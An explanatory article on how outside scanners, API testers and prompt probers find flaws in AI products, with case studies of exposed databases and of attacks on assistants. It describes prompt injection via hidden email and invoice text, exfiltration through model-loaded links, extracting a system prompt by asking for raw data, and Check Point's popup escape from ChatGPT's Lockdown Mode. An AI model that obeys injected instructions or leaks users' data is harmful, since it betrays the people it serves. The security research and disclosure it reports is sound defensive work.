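# AI product flaws that automated probing from outside found or could have found

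## What endpoint probing is and when it "could have found" a flaw

Endpoint probing is a way of looking for security flaws in a product by sending it requests over a network from outside and examining the responses. An endpoint is any address at which the product answers, such as a chat box on a web page, a route that a phone app calls in the background, or a port on which a database listens. The person probing has no source code or inside access, so testers also call this black-box testing. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, already describes the port and vulnerability scanning that people now use on AI products.

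An AI product usually consists of several programs behind one chat box. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes the assistant of an invented health insurer, which mirrors a real assistant that the security firm Quarkslab tested for a customer. Members type into a chat widget on a web page, and the widget sends each message to a route in the application code, the ordinary software that connects the product's parts. A router there passes the message to one of five agents, each with its own job. The agents can call four tools, which are functions that fetch data or act in other systems. A classifier screens for unsafe content, and a knowledge base holds internal procedures. An OpenAI language model writes the replies. It receives the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions about what to do and what to refuse, before it receives the member's message. *ProxyPrompt*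 (2026), a paper on protecting system prompts, notes that they may also contain sensitive information and filtering criteria. Most products also have accounts, so that members see only their own claims.

Of these parts, only the web page and the message route are meant to respond to requests from the public. The knowledge base, the logs and any model server the company runs itself should respond only to the application code. But each of them typically listens on a network port, and whether it responds to an outsider depends on how the firewall and login are configured.

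### Three families of tool

An exposure scanner checks a company's internet addresses and identifies the services running at each. Nmap's *Technique Described* explains how one of the best-known scanners does this. Nmap connects to an open port and waits about five seconds for a banner, a line of text that many services send to identify themselves. It compares any text it receives with about 3,000 stored signatures. If nothing matches, it sends short probes, such as a plain request for a web page, and compares the replies in the same way. If a reply matches no signature, Nmap prints it for the user to identify.

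This produces only an inventory. According to NIST, port scanners do not identify vulnerabilities, so someone still has to compare the versions with a list of known bad ones or run a scanner that does so automatically. Nuclei, an open-source scanner from the company ProjectDiscovery, uses thousands of small templates, each of which specifies a request and a rule for checking the reply. According to ProjectDiscovery's *Matchers*, a rule can test the reply's length, particular words or patterns in it, or its status code, the three-digit number a web server uses to report how a request went. Such a rule is a success check, which is whatever a tool uses to decide from a reply that a flaw is present. A success check can be very narrow. Tenable's *Clickhouse API Unauthenticated Access*, for example, detects only a ClickHouse database that answers without credentials.

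Cisco ran the whole sequence on servers for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Its researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find hosts with Ollama's usual port open, and used banners to exclude unrelated software. Then they sent each server a harmless test prompt with a known answer. Status code 200 and the right answer meant anybody could use the model. Codes 401 or 403 meant some access control blocked the request.

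An API tester sends an application's routes requests that are malformed or that the sender has no right to make. The easiest flaw to detect is a crash, which usually shows up as status code 500. Access violations are much harder to detect. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) explains that when a user asks for a record and gets it, a program can't easily tell whether the application should have refused. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Even a route that returns data without a login may be intentional, since a web shop wants people to browse before they sign in. So EvoMaster, the open-source tester that Sahin and colleagues extended, looks for inconsistencies. If the application forbids a user to delete a record but lets the same user overwrite it, a developer has probably forgotten a check. EvoMaster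 also flags any route that lets someone change or delete existing data without logging in. Sahin and colleagues accept that some of these alarms will be false.

Some newer API testers let a language model choose the requests, but models are bad at judging whether the flaws they find are real. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes an agent from the company XBOW that seemed to have read a server's password file but, because of a quoting mistake, had read its own. False positives are a bigger problem when real flaws are rare. If a test is right 99% of the time and only one case in 10,000 has the flaw, the test will flag about a hundred false cases for each real one, so a positive result is right roughly 1% of the time. XBOW therefore makes the model supply evidence that ordinary code can check. For example, if the agent suspects an SQL injection, where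 text from a user reaches the database as a command, it has to produce one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. The code then replays both requests and measures the difference.

In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe a prompt prober they modelled on the network scanner Nmap, with prompts in place of packets. A garak probe can send thousands of prompts in a run. Many of these attempt a direct jailbreak, which is a message typed by the user that makes a model break its operator's or developer's rules. Detectors then judge the replies. Some are trained classifiers, and others look for giveaway phrases such as "successfully jailbroken". Derczynski and colleagues concede that a phrase-matching detector catches only a single known issue. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe Microsoft's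 tool of the same name, which can also keep up a conversation in which one model writes the attacks and revises them after each refusal. A fixed rule, a classifier or another model scores the outcome.

Models do not answer the same way every time, so people who probe them with prompts repeat their prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives this as one reason for automation, because many repetitions yield an estimate of how likely a failure is. El Yadini likewise notes that a prompt that fails twice may work on the third attempt.

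A success check can depend heavily on inside knowledge, as it does with leaked system prompts. garak's detector measures how many of the real system prompt's four-character sequences appear in the reply, which is possible because the matching garak probe sets the system prompt itself before trying to extract it. Someone testing a stranger's product has no original to compare with. Escape's *Information Disclosure*, the documentation of an API tester with a prompt module, describes a check that looks instead for stock phrases such as "You are" and "Your role is". A model that invented a plausible system prompt would set off that check too.

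None of these tools can replace another. When garak is pointed at a chat box, it sends all its messages to that one address, so no number of prompts will reveal an open database on another port at the same company. An exposure scanner would list that database and the web server behind the chat page, but it wouldn't detect that the chatbot drops its rules when a user asks in the right way. Cisco's scanner did send a prompt, but it was a trivial question with a known answer, which shows only whether strangers can use the model. Vendors increasingly bundle several kinds of test, as Escape does, so a tool's label matters less than what it sent in a given run.

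### The four conditions

It is easy to say afterwards that a tool "could have found" a flaw. The claim needs a particular tool in view, and for that tool four things have to be true:

1. The flaw is reachable from outside.
2. The request that triggers it lies within what the tool generates.
3. The reply gives a success check something to recognise.
4. Finding it takes no account, second user, local machine or long wait beyond what the tool was given.

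Whether an outside probe can reach a server depends mostly on firewalls. NIST notes that an external scan covers only the ports that perimeter devices let through, and that scanning from inside usually uncovers more. The probe must also try the right port. Cisco's tool checked only the usual ports, so it would have missed an Ollama server on an unusual one, even if that server answered anyone who tried it.

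In Quarkslab's engagement, the flaw was reachable from the chat box, but the testers took many attempts to find a request that exposed it. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant, in a dozen different forms, to reveal something about itself, and all failed. The testers then demanded output as raw data instead of prose, and the second attempt of that kind got something back. A prompt prober limited to the earlier kinds of request could have run against the same chat box for a week and reported no flaw.

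Dolan-Gavitt names two kinds of flaw that are inherently difficult to validate automatically: access to other people's individual records, and errors in business logic, where the software works as written but the rules themselves are wrong. A tool can also mistake intended behaviour for a serious flaw. For example, many home storage devices deliberately let their web app read any file on the machine.

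The last condition, what the tool was given, is the easiest to forget. Several of the checks that Sahin and colleagues built need logins for at least two users, which an outsider can sometimes get by registering two accounts. XBOW's most reliable check needs the owner's help, because an outsider can't plant a secret in someone else's database. As XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* explains, the owner plants a secret string where no outsider should be able to read it, and a tool that retrieves the string has proved that it found a flaw.

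With the four conditions in hand, a disclosed case can receive one of four detectability grades:

- *Found by a tool*: an automated tool flagged the flaw, even if a person then confirmed it. ProjectDiscovery's *DeepSeek’s Data Breach* recounts such a case from January 2025, when a ready-made Nuclei template matched an open database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.
- *Could have been found by a tool*: a person found the flaw, but all four conditions held for a tool that existed at the time.
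- *Partly visible*: requests from outside can bring back some sign of the flaw, but at least one condition fails, so a tool would report only a hint or would need a person's help.
- *Not visible from an endpoint*: no request from outside triggers the flaw, or no reply carries any sign of it.

XBOW makes a similar distinction in its reports between "validated" findings, which its agents have exploited, and "informational" findings, which look suspicious but are unproven.

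An invented product, RentDesk, illustrates how the grading works. It is a chat assistant for the tenants of a large landlord. It stores their repair requests and writes its logs to an analytics database. Overnight, it also reads the invoices that suppliers email and marks the plausible ones for payment. It has three flaws.

The analytics database accepts connections from the public internet without a password. An exposure scanner with a suitable template can connect without an account, send one harmless query and immediately get data instead of a login error. All four conditions hold, so a tool could have found this flaw.

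The flaw in the repair requests is harder to detect. A tenant who changes the number at the end of a web address sees a neighbour's request. API testing tools change such numbers routinely, but here the tool would first need a login, and the reply would still be an ordinary page with code 200 and nothing to mark the record as somebody else's. The flaw is therefore graded partly visible. If the landlord gives the tool two accounts and plants a secret string in the second tenant's record, the same tool can confirm the flaw, and the grade rises. A grade therefore means little unless it comes with a statement of what the tool had at the start. A stranger usually has an address and perhaps an account that anybody can open.

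The last flaw, the only one of the three that pays the attacker directly, is that a supplier can hide a line of text in an invoice that makes the assistant approve it. A prober could deliver such text, since Lopez Munoz and colleagues mention email among the channels through which PyRIT can send a jailbreak. But the prober would get no reply. The approval appears in the landlord's ledger the next morning, where only staff can see it, so the flaw is not visible from an endpoint.

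### Discovering a flaw and recognising one

"Finding" a flaw can mean discovering a new one or recognizing a known one. In early 2026, researchers at the security firm Cyera discovered and disclosed a flaw that let anybody who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory that should have stayed private, without logging in. The flaw was listed as CVE-2026-7482; a CVE is a public identifier for one known flaw in a piece of software. *Bleeding Llama*, an article on detecting the flaw, reports that version 0.17.1 of Ollama fixed it. Once the fix is public, a scanner that can read a server's version number can recognize every older copy as affected without testing for the flaw. Recognition is useful, but someone must discover the flaw first, and the result is only as reliable as the information the scanner uses. NIST warns that scanners need frequent updates to their signatures and that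 an administrator can alter the banner from which a scanner reads the version.

Open databases fall somewhere in between. The kind of flaw is old and a template for it already exists, but nobody has yet noticed that this particular database is open. A match reveals a new exposure at the company, but not a new kind of flaw in the software. API testers and prompt probers are similar. They try known kinds of attack on applications and models where nobody may have tried them before, so they can find flaws that aren't on any list, as long as the flaws resemble something the tools' makers thought of.

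Whether outside probing could have found a flaw should be judged by the checks that existed at the time, because a competent engineer can write a template quickly once somebody has published the address, the request and the reply. For ClickHouse, the software behind DeepSeek's database, the answer varies by tool. Tenable's *ClickHouse Detection* (2025), a plugin that only recognises the software, dates from 7 February 2025, after the disclosure. But lanced00m (2024), in *AI PRP*, had proposed a check for exposed ClickHouse servers to Google's Tsunami scanner in April 2024, and Nuclei had a working template in time. Coverage also changes fast. Praetorian's *Julius* describes a tool that only identifies which AI server software answers at an address. Praetorian expanded it from 33 probes to 63 in a single release, and before then Julius would have missed servers running the newly added software,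 even though they were already answering requests.

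## The view that outside probing is undervalued: open databases and storage

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a database of DeepSeek users' chats that anybody on the internet could read. Much of the attention in AI security goes to "futuristic threats", they wrote, while "the real dangers often come from basic risks" such as a database exposed by accident. They said the immediate risks to AI applications come from the infrastructure and tools around the model, and urged security teams to keep these basics a top priority. If they are right, simple programs that try ports and logins are undervalued.

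People who hold this view often sell scanning. Wiz's post ends with an offer of a product demo, and Escape, which surveyed AI-built apps for flaws, sells the API tester that does such work. Their commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and the owners of several open databases closed them within hours or days of hearing about them. But it does affect which flaws the public hears about. A company whose tools look for open databases will report open databases, so a long list of them is poor evidence that they outnumber the flaws no scanner looks for. When Wiz says "often", it is making a comparison, which it supports with a single database. The cases of the past two years support the more modest claim that such exposures keep happening, that some are enormous, and that simple automatic checks can find most of them.

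### DeepSeek, step by step

DeepSeek had just become famous for its R1 reasoning model, and Wiz wanted to see how well the company had protected its systems against outsiders. The researchers started by looking for DeepSeek's subdomains, a step that tools can do without human help. They found about 30 by collecting names from public records (passive discovery) and trying likely names to see which existed (active discovery).

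Most of the 30 looked harmless, since they held things like the chat page, a status page and the documentation for programmers. A scan limited to the two standard web ports would have found nothing more. Wiz also scanned other ports and found two unusual ones, 8123 and 9000, open on some of the hosts. Port scanning is fully automatic as well, but somebody has to choose to scan beyond the web ports, which mostly depends on how much time they want to spend.

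The two ports led to ClickHouse, a database program that companies use for large volumes of logs. ClickHouse includes a web page for typing queries, and on DeepSeek's server this page worked without a login. The researchers ran a query that listed the tables. Fortune (2025) reported that they had found the database within minutes. A scanner template can run the same query. Wiz does not name the tools it used, but ProjectDiscovery describes a Nuclei match, which is enough for the grade *found by a tool*.

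One of the tables held more than a million log entries, starting on 6 January 2025. They contained chat histories, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. A simple program can search the rows for strings shaped like keys or email addresses, but recognizing customers' private conversations took a person or a program with some understanding of text. This is the least automatic step of the search, and it comes after the flaw is certain.

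Wiz says its researchers ran no intrusive queries beyond enumeration, although its description of the logs implies that they read at least a few entries. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured the server, an attacker might have used other queries to fetch passwords and files from it. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Communications of the ACM, considered this control over the database more critical than the leaked logs. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. No scanner did the work of finding the right people to tell and persuading them.

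### Storage at other AI companies

302.ai sells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through a single service. In October 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews found that strangers could read a storage bucket the company kept on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Images, videos and audio made up nearly all of the volume. The most sensitive part, which was much smaller, consisted of over 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses, and more than 26,000 ZIP files of conversations and their attachments. The bucket also held some chats from a customer-support chatbot that a maker of sex dolls had run through 302.ai.

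Cybernews thought the bucket was probably open by accident but could not be certain. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied them. A tool needs a bucket's name to find it, and can sometimes guess the name from the company's name or read it in the addresses of images on the company's site. One request then shows whether a stranger can list the files. The precise file count suggests that listing worked here, so a tool could have found this flaw.

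*Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, in Today's General Counsel, describes an exposed database at Vyro AI, a maker of image and chat apps. It held several days of logs from the company's apps, including users' prompts and the access tokens that keep people logged in. An attacker could have used those tokens to take over accounts. Search engines had indexed the database as early as February 2025, months before Cybernews reported it. Vyro could have found it by searching for the company's own addresses, which makes this a strong case for the view that such checks are neglected.

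Other data stores are open to anyone who registers. Chat & Ask AI, an app that lets people use other companies' models through its own chat window, kept its users' conversations in Firebase, a Google service that provides apps with storage and logins. An independent researcher who goes by Harry told 404 Media that a wrong setting let anyone become an "authenticated" user and read the app's storage. He had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. To see what the messages were, he extracted a sample of a million from 60,000 users, which is much more than Wiz took from DeepSeek.

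Only a scanner that could register itself would have found this flaw, and Harry went on to build one. According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, his tool found the same flaw in 103 of the 200 iOS apps he tested. Codeway, the developer of Chat & Ask AI, fixed all its apps within hours of his report on 20 January 2026. The AI toy company Bondu had a similar problem in the same month. Its web portal showed more than 50,000 children's chat logs to anyone with a Gmail account, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Gmail accounts are free, so the login is a small obstacle for a tool, but many scanners are built to stop at a login page and would have missed the problem.

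### Default passwords, and keys that every visitor receives

McDonald's job applicants use the McHire site to chat with Olivia, a recruiting bot from Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry noticed a login page for Paradox staff and tried 123456 as both user name and password. This gave them administrator access to a test restaurant. They then found a request that fetched an applicant's record by its number. By changing the number, they could read other applicants' contact details and chats. The numbers ran to about 64 million. Paradox fixed both flaws within about a day.

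An automated tool could have found the default password, because scanners have long included lists of default passwords and a successful login looks different from a refusal. The flaw in the records is only partly visible from outside, like the one in RentDesk's repair requests.

Wiz later ran a password check of this kind across the internet. It tested gateways running LiteLLM, a program that passes a company's requests to various model providers and holds the company's keys for them. Of the 3,074 gateways tested, 294 accepted an example admin key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). That exposed the provider keys and, in Wiz's tests, also opened a way into cloud accounts. This flaw is easy to detect, but outsiders may not easily get permission to test for it. Trying a password on a stranger's login page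 goes further than reading a public page, and the law in many countries treats it differently. Owners can scan their own gateways without this problem.

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and send each other messages, stored its data in Supabase, a hosted database service that a visitor's browser can query directly. The browser needs a key to do this, so the site sends one to every visitor in its JavaScript code, which is normal. A setting called row-level security is meant to control which rows each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not turned it on, so any visitor could use the key to access all the data without having to guess a password.

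Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that one exposed table held the agents' credentials, which an attacker could have used to post and send messages as any agent on the site. Another held personal information on more than 17,000 owners, and a further query brought up a table with 29,631 more email addresses. SecurityBrief UK adds that about 1.5 million API keys were exposed, along with thousands of private conversations, some containing OpenAI keys that people had shared. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, had said that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. He secured the database after Wiz contacted him.

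To find Moltbook's flaw, a tool would have had to use the key in the site's web pages to request some rows from the database and see whether any arrived. Just searching pages for keys would have been nearly useless, because every site built like Moltbook contains one and the tool would flag them all. In May 2025, before Moltbook existed, somebody scanned apps for databases that strangers could read in this way, so a tool could have found the flaw. Write access is harder to test from outside, because the obvious test is to change somebody else's data.

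The same setting shows why a check from outside can be better than one from inside. When journalists and researchers criticised the app builder Lovable for producing open databases, the company added a security scan that runs before an app goes online. But Semafor reported that the scan checked only whether access controls were switched on. A rule that let everybody read everything would pass as long as it was switched on. An outside probe tests whether the data is exposed by requesting it, which requires no knowledge of the rule.

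### Surveys of apps that AI tools built

Lovable is one of several services that write and publish a working web app from a plain description of what it should do, a practice called vibe coding. Since the services reuse the same few components, a mistake in one app is likely to turn up in thousands of others, and a tool that can detect it in one app can check the others for it.

The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the May 2025 scan covered 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170 of them let anyone read personal information. It also reports that about 70% of Lovable apps had row-level security switched off entirely. If both figures describe the same sort of app, a tool that checked only that setting would have flagged about seven apps for each one known to leak personal data.

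Escape's *Methodology* describes how the company collected its sample. Its researchers identified features that mark a page as a Lovable app and searched for them on Shodan. They added addresses that users had posted in two Reddit communities, then removed duplicates, sites whose main page failed to load, and pages that only advertised an app. This left over 4,000 Lovable apps and a few hundred from other builders. Escape reports more than 2,000 serious flaws in these apps.

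The security company RedAccess published a bigger survey in May 2026. While researching "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without approval), it found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED, as quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, instead described the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security, about 40% of which exposed sensitive data. PPC Land (2026), which also follows WIRED, counted close to 2,000 apps that seemed to expose private data. The share of the 380,000 assets that exposed sensitive data is therefore between 0.5% and 1.3%, depending on the account.

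Dor Zvi, who runs RedAccess, draws a stronger conclusion from this than Wiz does. He told Axios that he didn't think it was feasible to teach the whole world about security, and gave the example of his mother, who builds apps with Lovable. If he is right, many of these apps will never have an owner who checks them, so somebody outside will have to.

In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported that it had read 16,326 Supabase databases without credentials. Loupia (2026) writes in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that more than half contained personal data. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* that the contents included private messages and payment information. UpGuard blames AI coding agents, which leave row-level security off in many apps.

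The most informative survey is the one that the Hamburg security company Crissy Field carried out with the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, because it counts each stage separately. Its researchers didn't scan the internet for apps. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) gives the numbers that follow:

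- 34,545 of the projects stored their data in Supabase.
- 24,664 sent database entries to a visitor's browser on the first visit, before any login.
- 7,403 of those had email addresses among the entries.

The second check only involves loading a page as any visitor would and recording what the database sends. It still found a forum with over 80,000 profiles, and more than 200,000 chat messages. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) gives a smaller total for the same study, about 4,000 leaking apps, and mentions passport scans. The lower number is probably the better estimate of harm, since an email address in a database may be the contact address a shop wants its customers to see.

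More surveys of this kind appeared in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found 35,578 apps built with xAI's Grok that opened without a sign-in, some of them with internal data from X and about 30 other organisations. PlayGround.ru's *Приложения на базе ChatGPT массово оказались открытыми для всего интернета* reports that the company Pluto Security found publicly accessible business proposals and personal data in apps made with ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's tool for building and publishing websites.

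Adding these totals would be a mistake because one poorly secured app could appear in all three. UpGuard and Crissy Field both looked at Supabase databases in the same year, and RedAccess also covered Lovable.

### Real data, test data and data that is supposed to be public

The companies behind the app builders did not accept RedAccess's numbers. Amjad Masad, who heads Replit, told Axios that users choose whether an app is public and that a public app being reachable "is expected behavior". Base44's spokesperson, Blake Brodie, said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and that RedAccess had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to examine the rest. Lovable also complained that it had received no addresses. A related worry is that developers fill unfinished apps with invented customers or patients, whose records look the same to a scanner as real ones.

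This is correct as a point about scanners. It is the oracle problem again, with the added difficulty that the people in the rows may not exist. The drop from 24,664 to 7,403 in the Crissy Field study shows roughly how much this matters, since anyone who reported all 24,664 sites as leaks would be wrong about many of them.

But the objection doesn't refute the cases that people looked at. Axios itself verified several exposed apps, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal finances and another with a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Some of the apps its reporters had viewed were no longer public a few days later, after the companies heard about them, and owners have little reason to rush to hide invented data. The amount of data can also show that it is real, since a developer wouldn't make up 300 million chat messages to test an app.

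Doubt remains about small apps, which make up most of the surveys' totals. Researchers could settle it fairly by drawing a few hundred flagged apps at random, asking the owners what the data is, and publishing the share that was real and private. They would have to give the platforms the apps' addresses, and Base44 and Lovable have a point here. Until someone does this, the apps a survey counts are best treated as a list of places worth checking. Such a list is still useful to owners, who can tell at a glance whether the customers in a table are real.

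An open database of invented customers can also be an early warning. If the owner later puts the app to real use without changing its access rules, real customers' data will be just as exposed. A scanner that flags the database has correctly detected the missing access control, even if its report overstates the harm so far.

### Flaws in AI products and flaws in apps that AI built

An open database can belong to an AI product, as at DeepSeek, or to an ordinary web app whose code an AI product wrote. A parking company's booking site is not an AI product just because its owner made it with Lovable. A narrow definition of an AI product flaw therefore includes only the first kind, while a broad one includes both, on the grounds that the AI tool produced the mistake.

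The OECD's incident monitor interprets AI involvement broadly. Its entries are machine-written and do not represent the organisation's official views. Its entry on RedAccess, *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), treats AI as involved because AI tools created the apps. Another entry, *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), does so because the leak harmed people who used an AI system.

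Lovable takes a narrow view of its responsibility for open databases. According to the public record CVE-2025-48757, Lovable's row-level security was insufficient up to 15 April 2025 and let strangers read or change the tables of the sites it generated. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and includes a note that the supplier disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

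That defence works for a single careless customer, but it is much weaker when thousands of customers who have never heard of row-level security make the same mistake, because the tool is what they have in common. Researchers told Axios that some builders made apps public by default, which is a design decision in an AI product. Even on the narrow reading, then, the surveys are evidence of a few bad defaults in a few builders, though not of 16,000 separate flaws in AI products. Lovable's own platform also left thousands of users' projects open for 48 days, which counts as an AI product flaw however the term is read.

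| Case | What strangers could reach | Detectability grade | Counts as an AI-product flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Log database | Found by a tool | On both readings |
| 302.ai | Storage bucket | Could have been found by a tool | On both readings |
| Vyro AI | Log server | Could have been found by a tool | On both readings |
| Chat & Ask AI, Bondu | Chat histories | Could have been found by a tool that can register an account | On both readings |
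| McHire, staff login | Administrator account | Could have been found by a tool | On both readings |
| McHire, applicant records | Contact details and chats | Partly visible | On both readings |
| Moltbook | Whole database | Could have been found by a tool | On the wide reading; arguable on the narrow one |
| UpGuard and Crissy Field surveys | Supabase tables | Found by a tool, but often unclear whether private | Mostly on the wide reading only |
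| RedAccess survey | Public apps | Could have been found by a tool, but often unclear whether private | Mostly on the wide reading only |

Moltbook is hard to place because its users are AI agents, while the site is an ordinary message board that an AI wrote. Some apps belong in both groups. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an AI-powered teaching app built with Lovable and found 16 flaws, six of them critical. The worst was a reversed login check, which blocked users who had logged in and gave everyone else full access, including to the records of 4,538 student accounts. An outside tool would have found this flaw unusually easily, since it would have had full access without logging in. Khan reported the flaws to Lovable's support, which closed the ticket without a reply.

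## The view that endpoint scanning misses the flaws that matter

Many people who test AI agents worry less about open databases, which are a problem for any company, than about flaws that exist only because a language model reads text from strangers and can act on it. They doubt that a tool sending requests from outside will find those flaws.

Some of the clearest statements of this view come from people who like the tools. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes guidance on AI security, tried out Microsoft's prompt prober PyRIT on the kinds of attack that agents face. Their report, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), concludes that PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. A companion article from the Alliance, *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), gives the example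 of a tester who tells an agent to switch off a firewall and gets the reply that it will. PyRIT can record and score the reply, but it doesn't check whether the agent switched off the firewall. An agent would therefore fail the test if it only said it would do it, and pass if it refused in words but did it anyway. The Alliance recommends logging the agent's tool calls and comparing them with its replies, which requires the owner's cooperation.

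The makers of prompt probers are also frank about the limits of automated testing. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the tool's results have scientific validity, because scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared. NVIDIA, which maintains garak, uses human testing to complement automated tests and relies on it when deciding whether to release a model. Microsoft (2025) wrote that for complex agents "traditional testing isn't enough", but it was announcing new tests of its own at the time, and critics of scanning also have products to sell.

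### The argument in steps

Put together, the critics' argument runs roughly like this:

1. The worst harms in AI applications happen when content from strangers meets private data and powerful tools.
2. To cause such harm, an attacker usually needs an account, planted content, a victim's session, a program on the victim's machine, or time.
3. A tool that sends requests to one endpoint has none of these.
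4. So a clean result from such a tool is weak evidence that an application is safe from the worst harms.

Strangers' content is a worry because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* gives the example of a phishing email with a hidden instruction to send out all the victim's contact information. When the victim asks an agent to sort the unread mail, the agent reads the instruction and may follow it, which is called prompt injection. The attacker then needs a way to get the data out. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) describes a known trick, in which the attacker makes the model load a link with the private data in its address, so that the data appears in the logs of the attacker's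 server. The attacker never has to send the product a request.

OpenAI offers a setting that reduces this danger by giving up useful features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents Lockdown Mode as an option for people with higher security needs. Enterprise customers got it in February 2026, and personal accounts followed in June. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, blocks images from the internet, and turns off features such as Agent Mode and file downloads. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, liked that it relies on fixed rules rather than another AI system that an attacker might fool. But he also pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined data thief.

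Other testers describe similar dangers. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find flaws, warns about applications that run model-written code and about weak access control on the documents a model retrieves. *Agent Audit* (2026) locates the risks of agents in how they run tools and in how developers assemble their prompts and configure them, so the tool it introduces reads an agent's code and configuration files instead of probing from outside.

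This evidence shows that prompt injection can do serious harm, but not that the *worst* harms come from it. The critics support that comparison no better than Wiz supported its claim that the real dangers "often" come from basic risks. Chat & Ask AI exposed 300 million messages without anybody tricking a model. The critics would do better to claim only that some of the worst harms arise from prompt injection, which is easier to defend and enough to support their conclusion.

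### How Check Point got around Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 ChatGPT began letting users preview a web page inside ChatGPT when a chat contains the page's code. That code may come from a stranger, because users can open chats that other people have shared and talk to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that somebody else has set up. OpenAI therefore displayed the page inside two nested frames with a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the browser enforces. The page couldn't read ChatGPT's cookies, and if it tried to load something from another site, ChatGPT asked the user first.

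Alexey Bukhteyev of the security company Check Point found a gap in how the preview handled popup windows. The sandbox allowed popups and let them escape its restrictions. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by replacing the function that opens a popup with one that required approval. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that a page could still create a frame inside itself that had the original function. A popup opened from that frame ran outside the sandbox and therefore outside Lockdown Mode.

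The effect was worst in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app, where popups opened without a click. A malicious custom GPT could send a user's whole chat history to an attacker while the user was talking to it. In other versions, the popup imitated a ChatGPT update or a login page. OpenAI removed both popup permissions on 18 September 2026, and Check Point confirmed that the attack no longer worked before publishing it on 5 November. According to Duggan, Check Point reported no case of criminals using the flaw, and the flaw has no CVE number.

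Anyone could reach the flaw by opening ChatGPT and loading a preview. But it was in a page that ran on the user's own computer, so an automated tool would have needed to run a browser or the desktop app to find it. Sending requests to OpenAI's servers would not have triggered it.

The tool would also have needed to produce a page that creates a frame within itself and opens a popup from that frame. A professional browser tester might think of such a page, but it is very different from the jailbreaks and encoded questions that prompt probers mostly use. Those probers vary their prompts to make a model misbehave, and this flaw could occur even if the model behaved correctly.

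A tool that only sent prompts and read the replies could not have recognised that the attack worked. ChatGPT's reply could have been exactly the same block of code on 17 September, when the attack worked, as on 19 September, when it didn't, because OpenAI had changed only the permissions on the frame around it. A tool running a browser could have flagged the permission that let popups escape with a simple check, because the browser needs a frame's permissions in order to enforce them. That would have been only a hint of a flaw, since ChatGPT had a safeguard against popups and a person still had to find the way around it.

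Finally, the silent theft of chats required the desktop app, a malicious custom GPT and a user who talked to that GPT. A researcher can play both attacker and victim, but an ordinary scan isn't set up for either role. The flaw is therefore *partly visible* to a tool that runs a browser, and *not visible from an endpoint* to one that only sends prompts and reads replies.

This case is good evidence for the critics' view, and so are two others. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way to get data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Check Point Research later reported that a clipboard in that environment leaked data between accounts.

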